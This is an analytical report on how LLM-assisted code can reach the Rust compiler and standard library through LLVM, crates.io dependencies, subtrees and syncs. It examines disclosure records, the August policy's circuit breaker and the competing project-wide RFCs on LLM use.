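**LLVM** would consider the patch without prior agreement, unless it fixes a "good first issue". The newcomer has to review the code, label it as tool-generated and be ready to explain it. They can strengthen their case with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. LLVM's policy cites a PR with such a proof as an example of a valuable contribution. Here, Alive2 could reveal the overflow problem before a reviewer spends time on the patch. LLVM's maintainers decide whether to accept the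 patch, and the AI policy doesn't set a stricter standard for code that affects soundness.

**rustc** would almost certainly not accept the patch from the same person. The newcomer would first need to find a willing reviewer, and the change would have to be extremely unlikely to harm soundness. The Rust Project's August policy doesn't mention MIR optimisations, but it gives constructing MIR as an example of work that probably fails this test. The agent instructions list MIR optimisation as soundness-sensitive. A convincing proof might satisfy the policy's wording, which is about the likelihood of harm, but the policy has no provision for proofs. Even with a proof, an agent following its instructions would have to refuse to write the optimisation.

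Members of the rust-lang organisation are exempt from the soundness condition, so a member could submit it with a willing reviewer, thorough tests and disclosure, though the policy discourages this.

The stricter rule in rustc doesn't necessarily protect Rust users from this mistake, since they would still get the optimisation later through LLVM. A MIR optimisation can appear in the next nightly after it merges, but a new LLVM optimisation normally has to wait for a major LLVM version and then for Rust to adopt it. In the meantime, people who use LLVM for other languages may find the bug.

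## Crates.io packages used by the compiler and standard library

A submodule link identifies a commit in a public repository, where a reviewer can compare it with the previous one. For a crates.io package, the main repository records little more than a name, a version and a checksum, and an automated job updates dozens of packages at a time. The compiler team has rules on which packages the compiler may use but not on how contributors write them, and the registry has no known LLM rule, so each package's maintainers decide whether to allow LLM use. The only AI policy known to cover any of the packages considered here comes from the Bytecode Alliance, which develops the Cranelift code generator.

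### How a version gets into a build

Every Rust package has a manifest, `Cargo.toml`, that lists the other packages it needs. In April 2026 the standard library's manifest listed version 0.16.1 of hashbrown, which supplies the hash table behind `HashMap`. This allows Cargo to use 0.16.1 or any later 0.16 release, but not 0.17, because below version 1.0 a change in the second number means that existing users' code may break.

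A second file, `Cargo.lock`, records the exact version that Cargo chose from that range. Each entry for a registry package lists its name, version, registry, checksum and any dependencies. In a 2025 copy of the Rust Project's lock file, for example, addr2line was at version 0.21.0 and depended on gimli 0.28.1. A new release of either package has no effect on Rust until somebody changes the lock file.

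Cargo calculates the checksum from the package's contents. If anyone alters the package later, the checksum no longer matches and Cargo refuses to use it. This protects against tampering but doesn't identify who or what wrote the code. It also doesn't prove that the package matches its public source repository, because the owner uploads the package separately.

The three routes can also overlap. The standard library no longer uses the cfg-if package directly, but its manifest still lists it because backtrace, a submodule, needs it.

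### The weekly update

Most new versions arrive through an automated PR. According to the Rust Project's *Bump dependencies in Cargo.lock*, as of June 2026, a job runs every Sunday and updates packages to the newest versions that the manifests allow. It commits three lock files: one for the compiler and many of the tools, one for the standard library, and one for the program that builds the books. It then opens a PR titled "Weekly `cargo update`" and requests a reviewer from the dep-bumps group. If the previous week's PR is still open, the job replaces its contents, unless a reviewer has approved it and it is waiting to merge.

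The reviewer sees a list of package names with their old and new versions, and the matching changes to the lock files. The Rust Project's *Auto merge of #140353*, a weekly update from 2025, changed 36 packages for the compiler and tools alone. It updated blake3, a hashing library, from 1.8.1 to 1.8.2, and addr2line from 0.21.0 to 0.24.2. The addr2line jump was much larger, probably because the new version of backtrace in the same update needed it. Mark Rousskov approved the PR.

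The list doesn't include the code that changed, the names of the people who wrote or reviewed it, any disclosure of LLM use, or links to the packages' repositories. (A 2023 update in Cargo's repository, which the Rust Project made with a different bot, did have a table with such links.) A reviewer could look up all 36 packages and read every change, but that could take days. Reviewers probably rely instead on the test suite and on what they know about the packages.

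The August policy has little to work on here. A script writes the PR description, and the packages' code is exempt.

Reviewers sometimes hold a package back. In August 2025 a contributor, clubby789, replaced the automatic PR with one that kept libc, the package of C library declarations, at a fixed version for the compiler and the book builder. According to the Rust Project's log, both use another package, rustix, and clubby789 left notes to remove the restriction later. A reviewer worried about LLM-written code in a new release could do the same, but they would first have to know about the code. There is no known rule on when to hold a release back for this reason.

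### What the compiler team checks

Adding a new package takes more deliberation than updating an old one. As of April 2026, the Rust Project's policy on third-party and out-of-tree crates advises anyone who wants to add an outside package to consult the rest of the compiler team first. The policy has no test for whether a package is well maintained, and having a team member among the maintainers is preferred but not required.

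The team has more detailed rules for "out-of-tree crates", the packages it maintains itself in separate repositories. To create one, a team member proposes adding it to the policy's list and gets the team's agreement. The crate must normally use the same two licences as the compiler, follow the Code of Conduct and state how much maintenance users can expect. Major PRs should have more than one reviewer. Some of the reviewers can be people who are actively involved in the crate but have no approval rights in the main repository.

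These rules don't cover how people write the code. The team discussed an early version of them in 2019, according to the Rust Project's *Third Party out of tree crates*, long before LLM-written PRs were common. Beyond the listed requirements, a crate's maintainers may use "whatever practices are best suited to their group", which presumably lets them ban LLM-written code, welcome it or leave the matter open. The Code of Conduct applies in every case, but the clause that makes misrepresenting LLM use a violation is in the August policy, so it doesn't clearly extend to these crates.

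Under the crates policy, the language team should be involved if a new version of an out-of-tree crate would change the meaning of Rust programs. The PR that brings that version into the main repository should also have the same labels as a PR that made the change there directly. The project could write a similar rule for LLM-created code in its own crates, but it hasn't.

Tidy, the main repository's file checker, enforces part of this automatically. The Rust Project's *crates.io dependencies* requires anyone adding a new package to the compiler to put it on tidy's list of permitted packages. A comment in tidy's source code calls the compiler's list a "speed-bump". The table summarises tidy's checks.

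| Part of Rust | Packages on its permitted list | Licences allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 211 | Longer list |
| Standard library | 34 | Shorter list, with one exception |
| Cranelift code generator | 64 | Longer list |
| Cargo, rust-analyzer, GCC code generator | No list | Longer list, with named exceptions |

The figure of 34 overstates how many outside packages end up in a typical program. Some, such as hermit-abi and fortanix-sgx-abi, are for unusual platforms, and cc only helps with the build. The list also includes compiler_builtins, which is a subtree. Tidy also checks that the standard library doesn't use two versions of the same package or any procedural macros, which are packages that run during compilation to generate code.

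Tidy also checks indirect dependencies. If a new version of gimli needed a package that wasn't on the list, the check would fail until a person added it. But nearly every entry gives only a package's name, so any later version of that package passes. A package could be entirely handwritten when it joins the list, and an LLM could write most of its next release without anyone having to approve the package again.

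The two exceptions are a dummy version of windows-sys, which the project uses on purpose, and wit-bindgen-rt, which the project restricts to version 0.39.0 because it contains a binary blob (compiled code that people can't read as source). A newer version can't enter the compiler unless somebody edits the list. The project could do the same for any package whose development it no longer trusted, including one with a lot of unreviewed LLM code, so that each new version needed a fresh decision. This would be a lot of work, since somebody would have to edit the list for every bug fix.

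### Who owns the packages

libc and hashbrown belong to the Rust Project. The project's team list of August 2026 assigns libc to its crate maintainers, and a 2025 manifest from the Rust Project gives hashbrown's repository as `rust-lang/hashbrown`. Searches found no LLM rule for either, and the August policy doesn't cover them.

memchr, miniz_oxide, gimli and object have their repositories outside the rust-lang organisation. They search for bytes, decompress data, read debugging information and read executable files, respectively. Both the compiler and the standard library may use all four. Some of their maintainers may also work on Rust, but the project has no authority over their repositories.

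| Package | Owner | LLM rule |
|---|---|---|
| libc | Rust Project | None found |
| hashbrown | Rust Project, as of 2025 | None found |
| Cranelift | Bytecode Alliance | An AI tools policy, as of June 2026 |
| memchr, miniz_oxide, gimli, object | Outside the Rust Project | Not established |

The crates policy encourages owners to transfer compiler packages from personal accounts to rust-lang, which makes them project packages. It discourages leaving an outsider as the main owner with the compiler team only as a fallback. A transfer would give the team a say in the package's LLM rule but wouldn't bring the package under the August policy.

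### Cranelift's AI policy

Only the code that connects Cranelift to rustc is a subtree. Cranelift itself comes from crates.io as a set of packages, 16 of which are on the subtree's permitted list. The weekly job doesn't commit this subtree's lock file, so moving to a new version of Cranelift takes a separate update.

Cranelift belongs to the Bytecode Alliance, an organisation that develops software for running WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. In April 2026, after reading about the Linux kernel's policy, Adossi suggested in *A Policy on AI Coding Assistants* (2026) that the Alliance write down some reasonable defaults for its projects. Pat Hickey already had an informal rule that people who submit a PR should put in work proportionate to the work of reviewing it. One commenter mentioned spending 10 to 12 hours with Google's Gemini on a feature that another project's maintainers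 didn't want. Hickey estimated that the feature would have created 100 to 1,200 hours of reviewing and maintenance for them.

Chris Fallin, a Cranelift developer, raised a broader objection, citing Peter Naur's essay "Programming as Theory Building", which argues that the main aim of programming is for programmers to understand how the program does its job. On this view, a huge patch that nobody understands does harm even if it works. A similar concern about losing the project's "shared social and technical understanding" appears in the August policy.

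On 21 April Hickey announced that the Bytecode Alliance's technical steering committee had proposed a policy based on LLVM's. Till Schneidereit added the same day that the policy wasn't final but its gist would most likely stay the same. By June the Alliance had an AI tools policy among its governing documents, so it had probably adopted some version of the proposal.

If the final policy follows LLVM's, Cranelift contributors may use an LLM but must check its output before anyone else does. The policy is most likely to differ from LLVM's on labelling, which LLVM expects for substantial amounts of generated content. Hickey saw no need to require labels unless someone could give a reason, such as copyright. Adossi liked labels but thought they could be optional, and expected individual projects to adapt any common policy.

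The Alliance also maintains wit-bindgen, which is on the standard library's list of permitted dependencies. The Alliance's policy may therefore affect some of the standard library's WebAssembly code, as well as an alternative code generator that relatively few people use.

### The registry's rules

Anyone with an account can publish a package on crates.io, and nobody reviews the code first. The registry's usage policy took effect on 7 November 2023. According to *crates.io Policy Update RFC* (Bieniek, 2023), the crates.io team wrote it to deal with problems that had grown since 2017, particularly spam and name squatting (reserving package names without using them). The proposal, *3463 crates io policy update*, also limits programs that use the registry's interface to one request per second.

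A search found no LLM rule for packages hosted on crates.io, though the team may have amended the policy since 2023. The spam rules might apply to someone who published hundreds of useless generated packages, but they would also apply to someone who wrote such packages by hand. Any rule the team sets for contributions to the crates.io website applies to the website's code, not to the packages it hosts.

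Some Rust users would like the registry to label or filter packages written with AI. In *Should we have an AI Filter?*, a 2026 discussion on the Rust users' forum, one participant objected that about 150,000 existing packages wouldn't have a "no AI" marker, that adoption would take years, and that publishers could lie. The participant added that an LLM might learn the marker as boilerplate and put it in every file it generated. They thought an outside service that flagged packages and authors would be more practical, but expected false positives and disputes, and recommended judging the source code itself.

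The risk that publishers will lie about LLM use is a weaker objection than it looks, because tidy's licence check also relies on what publishers declare about their own packages, and the Rust Project still finds it useful. Tidy can check licences because Cargo manifests have a standard field for them. They have no such field for LLM use, so tidy couldn't enforce a ban on undisclosed LLM code from crates.io even if the project wanted one.

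### An LLM-assisted change to hashbrown

The following case is hypothetical. A contributor has an LLM write a faster way to remove entries from hashbrown's hash table. The patch uses unsafe code, and in one rare situation it reads memory that the table has already released. Here is how it could reach Rust users:

1. **The contributor opens a PR in hashbrown's repository.** A maintainer can reject it, request more tests or ask how the contributor wrote it. No known rule requires the contributor to mention the LLM.
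2. **A maintainer publishes the next 0.16 release.** They could still leave the patch out. After publication they can "yank" the release, which stops Cargo from choosing it for new lock files but doesn't affect lock files that already include it.
3. **The Sunday job adds the release to the standard library's lock file.** Nobody has to make a decision at this stage.
4. **Tidy and the test suite run.** The licence hasn't changed and hashbrown is on the permitted list, so tidy passes. The tests would stop the update only if one of them happened to trigger the rare case.
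5. **A reviewer looks at the weekly PR.** The new hashbrown version is one line in the list. The reviewer can reject the whole update or hold hashbrown back, as clubby789 did with libc.
6. **The release goes into nightly, then beta, then stable.** This takes roughly six to twelve weeks. If a user reports the bug in that time, a developer can open a PR to restore the old version. Once the code is in stable Rust, the project has to publish a corrected release.

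If the maintainers numbered the release 0.17 instead, the Sunday job would skip it. Somebody would have to edit the standard library's manifest and open a PR. That PR might update only hashbrown, and its reviewer would have more reason to read the new code. With a 0.16 release, the maintainer who merged the patch in step 1 may well be the last person to read it before it reaches users.

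## Whether disclosure survives the move into the main repository

Even if the hashbrown contributor had told the maintainers about the LLM, Rust's reviewers probably would not have known. The note would be in a PR description or commit message in hashbrown's repository, and the Sunday job copies neither. How much of a disclosure reaches the main repository depends on how the code gets there and where the author wrote the note.

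### How the main repository records LLM use

An LLM-created PR to the main repository leaves up to three records. The author writes a disclosure, the reviewer adds the `ai-assisted` label, and the PR appears in a private Zulip channel. The Rust Project's guide to reviewing such PRs lists adding the label as the reviewer's first step.

The August policy doesn't explain how PRs get into the channel, but the project's bot can already post them there. According to the Rust Project's documentation, maintainers can list a label in a configuration file, and the bot then posts to a chosen Zulip channel whenever somebody adds that label. The message can include the PR's number, title, author and assignees. If `ai-assisted` works this way, a PR that its reviewer forgets to label won't reach the channel, even if the author disclosed everything.

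All members of the rust-lang organisation can read the channel. Under the Rust Project's policy, it is for collecting information about the experiment, not for adding another stage of approval. The project wants to know whether people are doing useful things with LLMs, learning, and coming back with more PRs. Members may discuss whether a PR meets the experiment's conditions, but they must raise technical questions on the PR or in a public channel. The author's effort, style and intentions are off-topic.

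In one of the Rust Project's examples of good disclosure, the author explains that they wrote three commits by hand, had an LLM review them, and removed a field that the review found was no longer in use. One of the bad examples is a "Co-Authored-By" trailer naming Claude Opus 4.6. A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, in a fixed format that programs can search for. This one identifies the model but not what the author used it for.

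The Rust Project's agent instructions, `AGENTS.md`, ban agents from adding "Co-Authored-By" trailers. Instead, before pushing a change, the agent must remind the user to disclose LLM use in the PR description. People must also write their own commit messages, so the commits in an LLM-created PR may show no sign of the LLM.

### What gets into the git history

Git stores commit messages with the code, so anyone who downloads the repository gets them. GitHub stores PR descriptions and labels separately, but the Rust project's merge tools copy the description into the message of the merge commit, which joins the PR to the main branch. A disclosure in the description therefore becomes part of Rust's git history. For example, the merge commit for the Rust project's *Update bors configuration* includes the author's explanation and the line that requested a reviewer.

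The tools leave out any text between the markers `homu-ignore:start` and `homu-ignore:end`. The Rust Project's PR template of 20 August 2026 has both disclosure checkboxes between these markers, so the yes-or-no answer stays only on GitHub. The author's explanation gets into the Git history only if it is outside the markers.

Another copy of the Rust Project's template, dated 3 September, opens with a request to disclose LLM use according to the guidelines, where the August copy has the checkboxes. Either wording could be the newer one, since a copy can lag behind the original. With either template, authors who don't want a permanent record of their disclosure can write it between the markers.

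A search of the git history for "LLM disclosure" would therefore find some LLM-created PRs but couldn't prove that the rest were handwritten. A trailer in a commit message could also be lost, because the Rust project's merge bot has a command that combines all of a PR's commits into one with a new message.

### The argument over a permanent record

In a June discussion of jyn514's proposal, before the project adopted the policy, walterhpearce objected that a label would leave no record outside GitHub. Anyone studying the code would have to query GitHub for every labelled PR and match the results to commits. A commit trailer would stay with the code, and trailers usually name the model too.

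walterhpearce wanted to be able to find out which models people were using, how well each performed and which code came from a particular one. The project might need to know this in a hurry if a government banned a model or somebody found that one was malicious. jyn514 thought it unrealistic to remove everything that one model had written. Later changes build on earlier ones, so taking out the old code would usually amount to a full rewrite.

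jyn514 was more worried about harassment. Years from now, outsiders could search the history for people who had used LLMs. Moderators can lock the discussion on a PR, but they can't take a line out of an old commit without rewriting the history of the whole main branch.

Another participant, TheElectronWill, thought the "Co-Authored-By" trailer was misleading because an LLM isn't an author under European law. Someone else replied that nobody had minded when bots were listed as authors, but still considered the trailers poor data. Most of the trailers come from Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, while Codex and some other tools don't add them by default. Copilot, Cursor and OpenCode also put their own names in the trailer when the model belongs to another company.

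*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examines a year of commits, up to 29 July 2026, for explicit AI markers in 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen registries. Claude Code accounted for 57% of the tools and models named, Copilot for 28% and Codex for 1.4%. Some of the difference may only reflect how many people use each tool.

The same scan found markers in 2.93% of all commits and in 1.96% of commits to Cargo packages (about 600 of 30,620). These are minimum figures, since people can use an LLM without leaving a marker. On rust-lang/rust, the scan would miss nearly all disclosures that follow the August policy. Those disclosures are usually ordinary prose in a merge commit, and the scan skipped merge commits and ignored tool names in ordinary prose.

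By 10 June the discussion had moved towards a compromise. Two project members favoured recording LLM use in the merge commit. One of them saw no need to mark each commit, and the other cared more about whether the merge involved an LLM than about the model's name. jyn514 had suggested that a bot could add the label to the PR description, which would put it in the merge message, and walterhpearce was willing to accept such a record. The policy of 5 August requires the label but doesn't mention the bot. Unless the project has added one since, the permanent record still depends on what authors write and where they put it.

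### After a sync, an update or a release

When code comes from another repository, the main repository's merge message describes the sync or update, not the original changes. The table shows what happens to a disclosure the original author made upstream.

| Where the author disclosed | Subtree sync | Submodule update | Crates.io release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message | Normally arrives with the commit | Stays in the linked repository's history | Stays in the package's source repository |
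| PR description | Arrives only if the upstream merge message includes it | Stays in the linked project | Stays in the source project |
| Label | Stays on the upstream PR | Stays on the linked project's PR | Stays on the source project's PR |

A subtree sync keeps the most information about a change, because the sync tools carry over individual commits with their messages. But the tool teams' disclosure rules mostly concern PRs. Miri requires a statement in the PR, Clippy follows the August policy, and rust-analyzer asks for disclosure without specifying where. Projects on GitHub can choose whether their merge messages include the PR description. If a tool's repository omits the description, someone reading the code in rust-lang/rust has to find the original upstream PR and check it for a disclosure.

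GitHub links a bare PR number such as #4321 to the PR with that number in whichever repository is displaying the commit. A number that refers to a Miri PR in Miri's repository may therefore link to an unrelated compiler change in the main one.

The sync PR's description rarely includes notes on how people wrote the changes. The one for Miri's 16-commit sync in 2025, for example, had none. A maintainer could list the LLM-created changes there, though no known rule requires this. Labeling the whole sync `ai-assisted` would be less useful, since it wouldn't identify which commits were LLM-created.

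Disclosure is more likely to survive in the other direction, from the main repository to Clippy. When a compiler contributor repairs Clippy in the main repository, the merge message should include the PR description, and Clippy's history has at least one such merge commit from the main repository. So an LLM disclosure in a compiler PR can reach Clippy's maintainers with the code, provided the author wrote it outside the two markers.

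A submodule update copies only the identifier of a commit, not the commit messages. No messages are lost, because anyone can download the linked repository and search its history up to that commit. For LLVM, they could search for "Assisted-by", the trailer LLVM suggests for naming a tool. They would miss small amounts of generated content, which need no label, and might miss notes in PR descriptions.

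LLVM suggests labelling a change with a trailer, while Rust's guide treats a trailer as a bad example of disclosure because it leaves out the purpose. A developer who uses the same coding agent for both projects has to change its settings or instructions between them. `AGENTS.md` bans only "Co-Authored-By", so an "Assisted-by" line in a rustc commit wouldn't break that rule, but it wouldn't be enough as a disclosure.

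A crates.io package contains the source files for one version, without the commit history. Cargo usually adds a file identifying the commit that the publisher packaged. Starting from that commit, a reader looking for a disclosure would have to find the source repository, the commits since the last release and the PRs behind them, then repeat this for every other package in that week's update.

A publisher could disclose LLM use in the package itself if manifests had a field for it. In *Should we have an AI Filter?*, someone speaking as a member of the language team couldn't imagine Rust ever adding a language attribute for AI use, but raised the possibility of a convention for package metadata that people would check the way they now check licences. A metadata entry would be included in each release, but one entry for a whole package couldn't show which code came from an LLM.

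### How the circuit breaker might count a sync

Missing disclosures also affect the August policy's limit on LLM-created PRs. If more than half of the PRs merged in a six-week window, the length of a release cycle, are LLM-created, the Rust Project's circuit breaker stops further LLM-created PRs from merging until the share falls below 50%. The pause lasts at least ten days, which is also the length of the project's formal comment period.

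The rule is meant to keep LLMs from overwhelming the codebase or becoming necessary in practice to contribute. During a pause, members would discuss how the experiment is going, whether it still includes people who choose not to use LLMs, and whether to change the policy. The project strongly suggests automating the limit, because inconsistent enforcement would cause resentment.

A program would need a rule for counting a sync, and the 5 August text doesn't give one. As an invented example, the main repository merges 1,000 PRs in six weeks, 490 of them LLM-created, and then a sync brings in 60 upstream changes, 50 of them LLM-created.

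| How the sync counts | LLM-created | Total | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sync | 490 | 1,000 | 49.0% | Merging continues |
| As 60 separate changes | 540 | 1,060 | 50.9% | Merging pauses |
| As one LLM-created PR | 491 | 1,001 | 49.1% | Merging continues |
| As one other PR | 490 | 1,001 | 49.0% | Merging continues |

Before the sync, there are 490 LLM-created PRs and 510 others. Counting the upstream changes separately adds 50 to the LLM-created total and 10 to the rest, which puts the LLM-created PRs ahead, 540 to 520. Compiler contributors would then have to stop merging LLM-created PRs because of work that another team had accepted under its own rules.

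Separate counting could also end a pause. If 510 of the 1,000 PRs were LLM-created, the share would be 51% and merging would stop. A sync with 50 handwritten changes and 10 LLM-created ones would lower it to 520 of 1,060, or 49.1%. Merging could then resume after the ten days, even though nobody had changed how they worked in the main repository.

The policy's wording favours counting a sync as one PR, because the limit applies to merged PRs, the policy covers only rust-lang/rust, and a sync is a single PR there. Counting the changes separately would also be hard to do properly. Someone would have to establish which of the 60 changes were LLM-created, but many of the disclosures, if contributors had made any, would still be in the upstream repository, and any LLM-created change without a visible disclosure would look handwritten.

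The simplest program would probably count `ai-assisted` labels. If a sync has no assigned reviewer, nobody is responsible for adding the label, so the sync would normally count as one PR without LLM involvement. This is workable, but the circuit breaker would then measure what people submit directly to the main repository. In the invented example, more than half of the incoming changes are LLM-created while the official share stays at 49%. Counting labels is a reasonable way to check whether the main repository's contributors have come to depend on LLMs, but a poor way to check how much LLM-written code is in the codebase.

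Searches found no later guidance on counting and no published figures for the share of LLM-created merges. As of 23 October, the *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* thread hadn't covered the question either. Since the label is public, an outsider could make a rough count, though it would miss unlabelled PRs.

### The crates.io website and voluntary disclosure

Not every Rust team had settled on mandatory disclosure. In May 2026, while the August policy was still a proposal, the crates.io team considered a rule for its own repository. That repository contains the code that runs the registry's website, none of which goes into the compiler or standard library.

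In *Add AI tools policy* (PR 13726), Turbo87 (2026) proposed copying the guidelines of CPython, the main implementation of Python, except for one sentence about testing that relied on a document crates.io doesn't have. Under the guidelines, contributors are responsible for what they submit and must be able to explain it. Disclosure in the PR description is "appreciated, while not required". Turbo87 thought this matched how the team already worked.

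clarfonthey, who also took part in the debate on the main repository's policy, recommended a firm requirement to disclose, but with no punishment for forgetting. The main reason was that reviewers would know what they were dealing with. Even projects that welcome AI tools ask for this, according to clarfonthey, who gave the example of Ghostty, a terminal program. curl, a tool for transferring data, asks for disclosure in security reports. clarfonthey also accepted that crates.io probably gets few enough PRs for the team to ask each author individually, which weakens the case for a formal rule there.

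A CPython developer, speaking personally, had already raised a more basic objection in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, where they argued that reviewers now have to assume every PR involved AI. Authors can easily leave out a trailer, so disclosure is a courtesy to reviewers, and it would be naive to take a missing trailer as proof of handwritten code.

The objection is right about silence, and it applies equally to a PR in the main repository with no disclosure. It is less convincing as an argument against mandatory disclosure. Nelson argues that a clear rule lets moderators judge what somebody did and consider their intentions only when deciding how to respond. Under a voluntary rule like CPython's, an author who doesn't mention an LLM has done nothing wrong.

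People who work on the website may also have different obligations. The Rust Foundation is the non-profit that supports the Rust Project, and its *Internal AI Usage Policy*, dated 4 May 2026, covers its staff and contractors. They should disclose significant AI involvement in commit messages, PRs or documentation "where appropriate", and departments can set their own procedures. The Foundation supports the crates.io team, so a Foundation employee might have to disclose that an LLM contributed to a website change when a volunteer making the same change would not.

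Turbo87's PR was still open on 22 May, and searches found no record of whether the team merged it. CPython's developers expected to keep revising the original text. *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*, which announced it, describes it as "not a final word". Turbo87 was also prepared to replace the crates.io version if the Rust Project adopted a common policy. Two proposals for one were open at the time, and Turbo87 thought neither was close to consensus.

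## One rule for the whole project or a rule for each team

Two proposals for a common policy, RFC 3950 and RFC 3959, were open in May 2026. An RFC, or request for comments, is Rust's formal way of proposing a significant change to the language or to how the project works, and anyone can open one. Neither RFC is known to have become policy, but by late November the project's leadership council had chosen a group of maintainers to work on LLM policy.

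### RFCs 3936 and 3950: a minimum for everyone

The Rust Leadership Council's April *leadership council update* (2026) describes two early responses to an increase in "slop" submissions. One was an interim proposal for the main repository. The other, which became RFC 3936, was about the kinds of contribution the project wanted. Its central idea was that contributors should "be present" in their work, whether or not they used AI.

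On 17 April, the day jyn514 proposed the policy for the main repository, traviscross (2026) narrowed that idea to AI-generated work alone in RFC 3950, *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work*. The RFC would have applied to PRs, issues and comments everywhere in the project. It would have let people submit AI-generated work only if they had taken an active part in creating it, had checked it carefully, had reason to believe they understood it, and could explain it to a reviewer. It would also have barred them from feeding a reviewer's questions to an AI tool and pasting back the answers.

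traviscross included only rules that project members already seemed to agree on, which left out disclosure. Part of the reason was research on trust. traviscross cited a paper, *The Transparency Dilemma*, which found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less, even when disclosure is mandatory. Another participant, nnethercote, replied that hiding it is worse, because readers who notice will object to the dishonesty as well as to the LLM. alice-i-cecile argued that traviscross had confused trust in a contribution with trust in a person. A reviewer should trust an LLM-written patch somewhat less, and can do so without thinking less of its author.

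Without disclosure, moderators would have had to judge whether somebody had taken care or understood the code. alice-i-cecile, an experienced reviewer, doubted that reviewers could reliably tell. traviscross came to share the doubts about fair enforcement and closed the RFC on 24 May, adding that the Code of Conduct should be the project's only moderation policy. Guidance on using LLMs well could still exist, but without the threat of a ban.

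The moderators said this was the author's choice, not the project's, and that someone else could revive the idea. They named RFC 3959 as the only other RFC on the subject, so RFC 3936 was presumably no longer active either.

### RFC 3959: from disclosure to a ban

clarfonthey (2026), in *Project-wide LLM policy*, opened RFC 3959 on 4 May. It covers the rust-lang organisation on GitHub, and it changed so much within ten days that descriptions of it from early and late May contradict each other.

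The first version put "honesty over purity" and required contributors to disclose any LLM use that affected the result. Maintainers had wide discretion over how much of this use to accept, and teams could write their own rules for it, with extra limits in spaces shared by several teams. Trivial use, where the LLM had no creative input, was always allowed. clarfonthey wanted to avoid pushing people to hide their LLM use, since some team members had indicated that they might keep using LLMs and not disclose it for fear of the consequences.

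On 14 May clarfonthey changed the RFC to disallow all non-trivial LLM use. The main reason was news that Colossus, a data centre in Memphis whose harms the RFC already criticised, now powered Claude Code. The RFC kept disclosure, but contributors would now use it to show that an LLM had not affected the output. If they disclosed non-trivial use, reviewers would reject the contribution and take no further action. Repeatedly lying about such use would violate the Code of Conduct.

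The change weakens the original argument from honesty. Under the first version, a contributor who admitted using an LLM might still get the patch merged, but under the second, admitting it guarantees rejection. clarfonthey had raised this problem a few days earlier, in reply to someone who wanted a ban, and expected some people to respond to a full ban dishonestly. The revised RFC reduces the penalty for honesty as far as a ban can, but can't remove it.

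On 11 June Oli Scherer took the RFC off the leadership council's list of topics because there was nothing concrete for the council to discuss yet. Someone could nominate it again once the main repository's policy was settled. The RFC was still open on 12 June, and searches found no later decision.

### What the proposals would change outside the main repository

The table is based on the assumption that teams would change their rules to match an accepted RFC. clarfonthey planned for this to happen gradually. The RFC does not supersede policies for particular teams or repositories, but the project could adjust them "for consistency" afterwards.

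| Code | RFC 3950 | RFC 3959, first version | RFC 3959, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy | Little change | Trivial changes no longer need disclosure | Ends LLM-created code, except trivial changes |
| Miri | Little change | Trivial completions no longer need a mentor | Ends the mentor exception for non-trivial code |
| rust-analyzer | Little change | Disclosure becomes compulsory | Ends permission for non-trivial AI-written code |
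| Cargo, compiler-builtins, libc, hashbrown | First known rule: check, understand and explain | First known rule: disclose | First known rule: no non-trivial LLM use |
| LLVM, GCC, memchr and other outside projects | No change | No change | No change |

The fourth row has the largest changes. RFC 3950 would have changed little for the three tools that already have rules, but it would have set a minimum standard for Cargo and several standard library components. RFC 3959 would also cover the build workarounds that people send only to Rust's copy of LLVM, because that copy is in the rust-lang organisation.

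A single rule for the whole project is hard to apply to code that somebody else wrote. programmerjake asked whether RFC 3950 would accidentally stop a contributor from copying a useful method into the standard library from itertools, a popular library, because the contributor wouldn't have been "in the loop" when the author wrote it. traviscross agreed that this was a flaw and wondered how anyone could be sure that a stranger had followed the policy. A possible fix was to exempt third-party code, but only if its author had acted independently, so that the exemption didn't become a loophole.

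The same difficulty would arise with a subtree sync. A common rule would largely solve it for Miri or Clippy, since contributors would have met the same standard upstream, but it wouldn't help with memchr or LLVM. programmerjake thought that people can usually trust a widely used library without checking every line, but can't trust the same amount of LLM output that way. That reasoning is sensible for code written years ago but becomes less useful as the library's own developers start using LLMs.

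### The case for local rules

Tools fail in different ways, so one rule can't cover everything each team needs without many special cases. rust-analyzer's requirement to cite the matching rustc code makes sense because the two programs have to agree, but it would be pointless in Cargo. The project could still set a minimum and let teams add to it, which is how Turbo87 understood RFC 3950. Differences in risk also don't explain why some of the riskiest code, such as compiler-builtins, has no known rule.

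Local rules also leave the decision with the people who do the reviewing. A Miri maintainer who mentors someone gives up their own time, which a committee can't easily promise for them. Turbo87 argued that it would also be unfair for the main repository's policy to set the rules for everyone else, since only the teams responsible for that repository had a say in it. The best reply is that a team's choices affect people outside it. Compiler contributors, for example, have to repair Clippy and Miri when their changes break those tools. This gives other teams a fair claim to some say, but hardly the right to decide who must review what.

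Nelson writes that Rust operates by consensus and quotes the August policy's view that the project will probably never reach consensus on AI tools. But no project-wide proposal is known to have reached a vote. traviscross withdrew RFC 3950 over enforcement and the role of the Code of Conduct, and the council set RFC 3959 aside without judging it. There is good evidence that members disagree about LLMs in general, but much less that they would reject a short list of minimum rules, an idea that Turbo87 and Pete LeVasseur both supported.

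LeVasseur preferred RFC 3950 partly because it wouldn't ban things that members such as Niko Matsakis were already doing successfully. thomcc preferred jyn514's stricter approach. So even a minimum rule for the whole project would have required some people to accept less than they wanted. clarfonthey's revision in May moved the remaining RFC further from a compromise.

### The case for a common rule

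thomcc worried that a permissive policy for the whole project and a restrictive one for the main repository would confuse contributors and team members alike. Anyone who works on the compiler, Miri and rust-analyzer already has this problem, with three sets of rules on disclosure alone.

A common rule isn't necessarily easier to follow, though. apiraino read RFC 3950 from a contributor's point of view and still wondered what was allowed. traviscross responded with more definitions and explanations. The August policy is much longer, but its examples settle many ordinary cases. Somebody fixing one bug in Clippy may therefore be better off with a detailed local page than with five general principles. Teams can also agree on a common text voluntarily, as the Clippy team did when it adopted the August policy.

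There may be an easier way to reduce the confusion. The Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026) reports that David Wood proposed a "comprehensibility" team to help other teams draft and update their charters, processes and policies. Each team would have the final say on content. The proposal had finished its comment period by mid-July, and the project expected to accept it. Such a team could make sure that every repository states its LLM rule in the same place and in the same terms, even if the rules differ.

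jyn514's argument that a single rule would make it easier to bring tools into the main repository holds only for future code. Most of a tool's existing code would still date from before the rule, and nobody could reconstruct how people had written it. The project would have to judge the old code by reading and testing it, as it would today.

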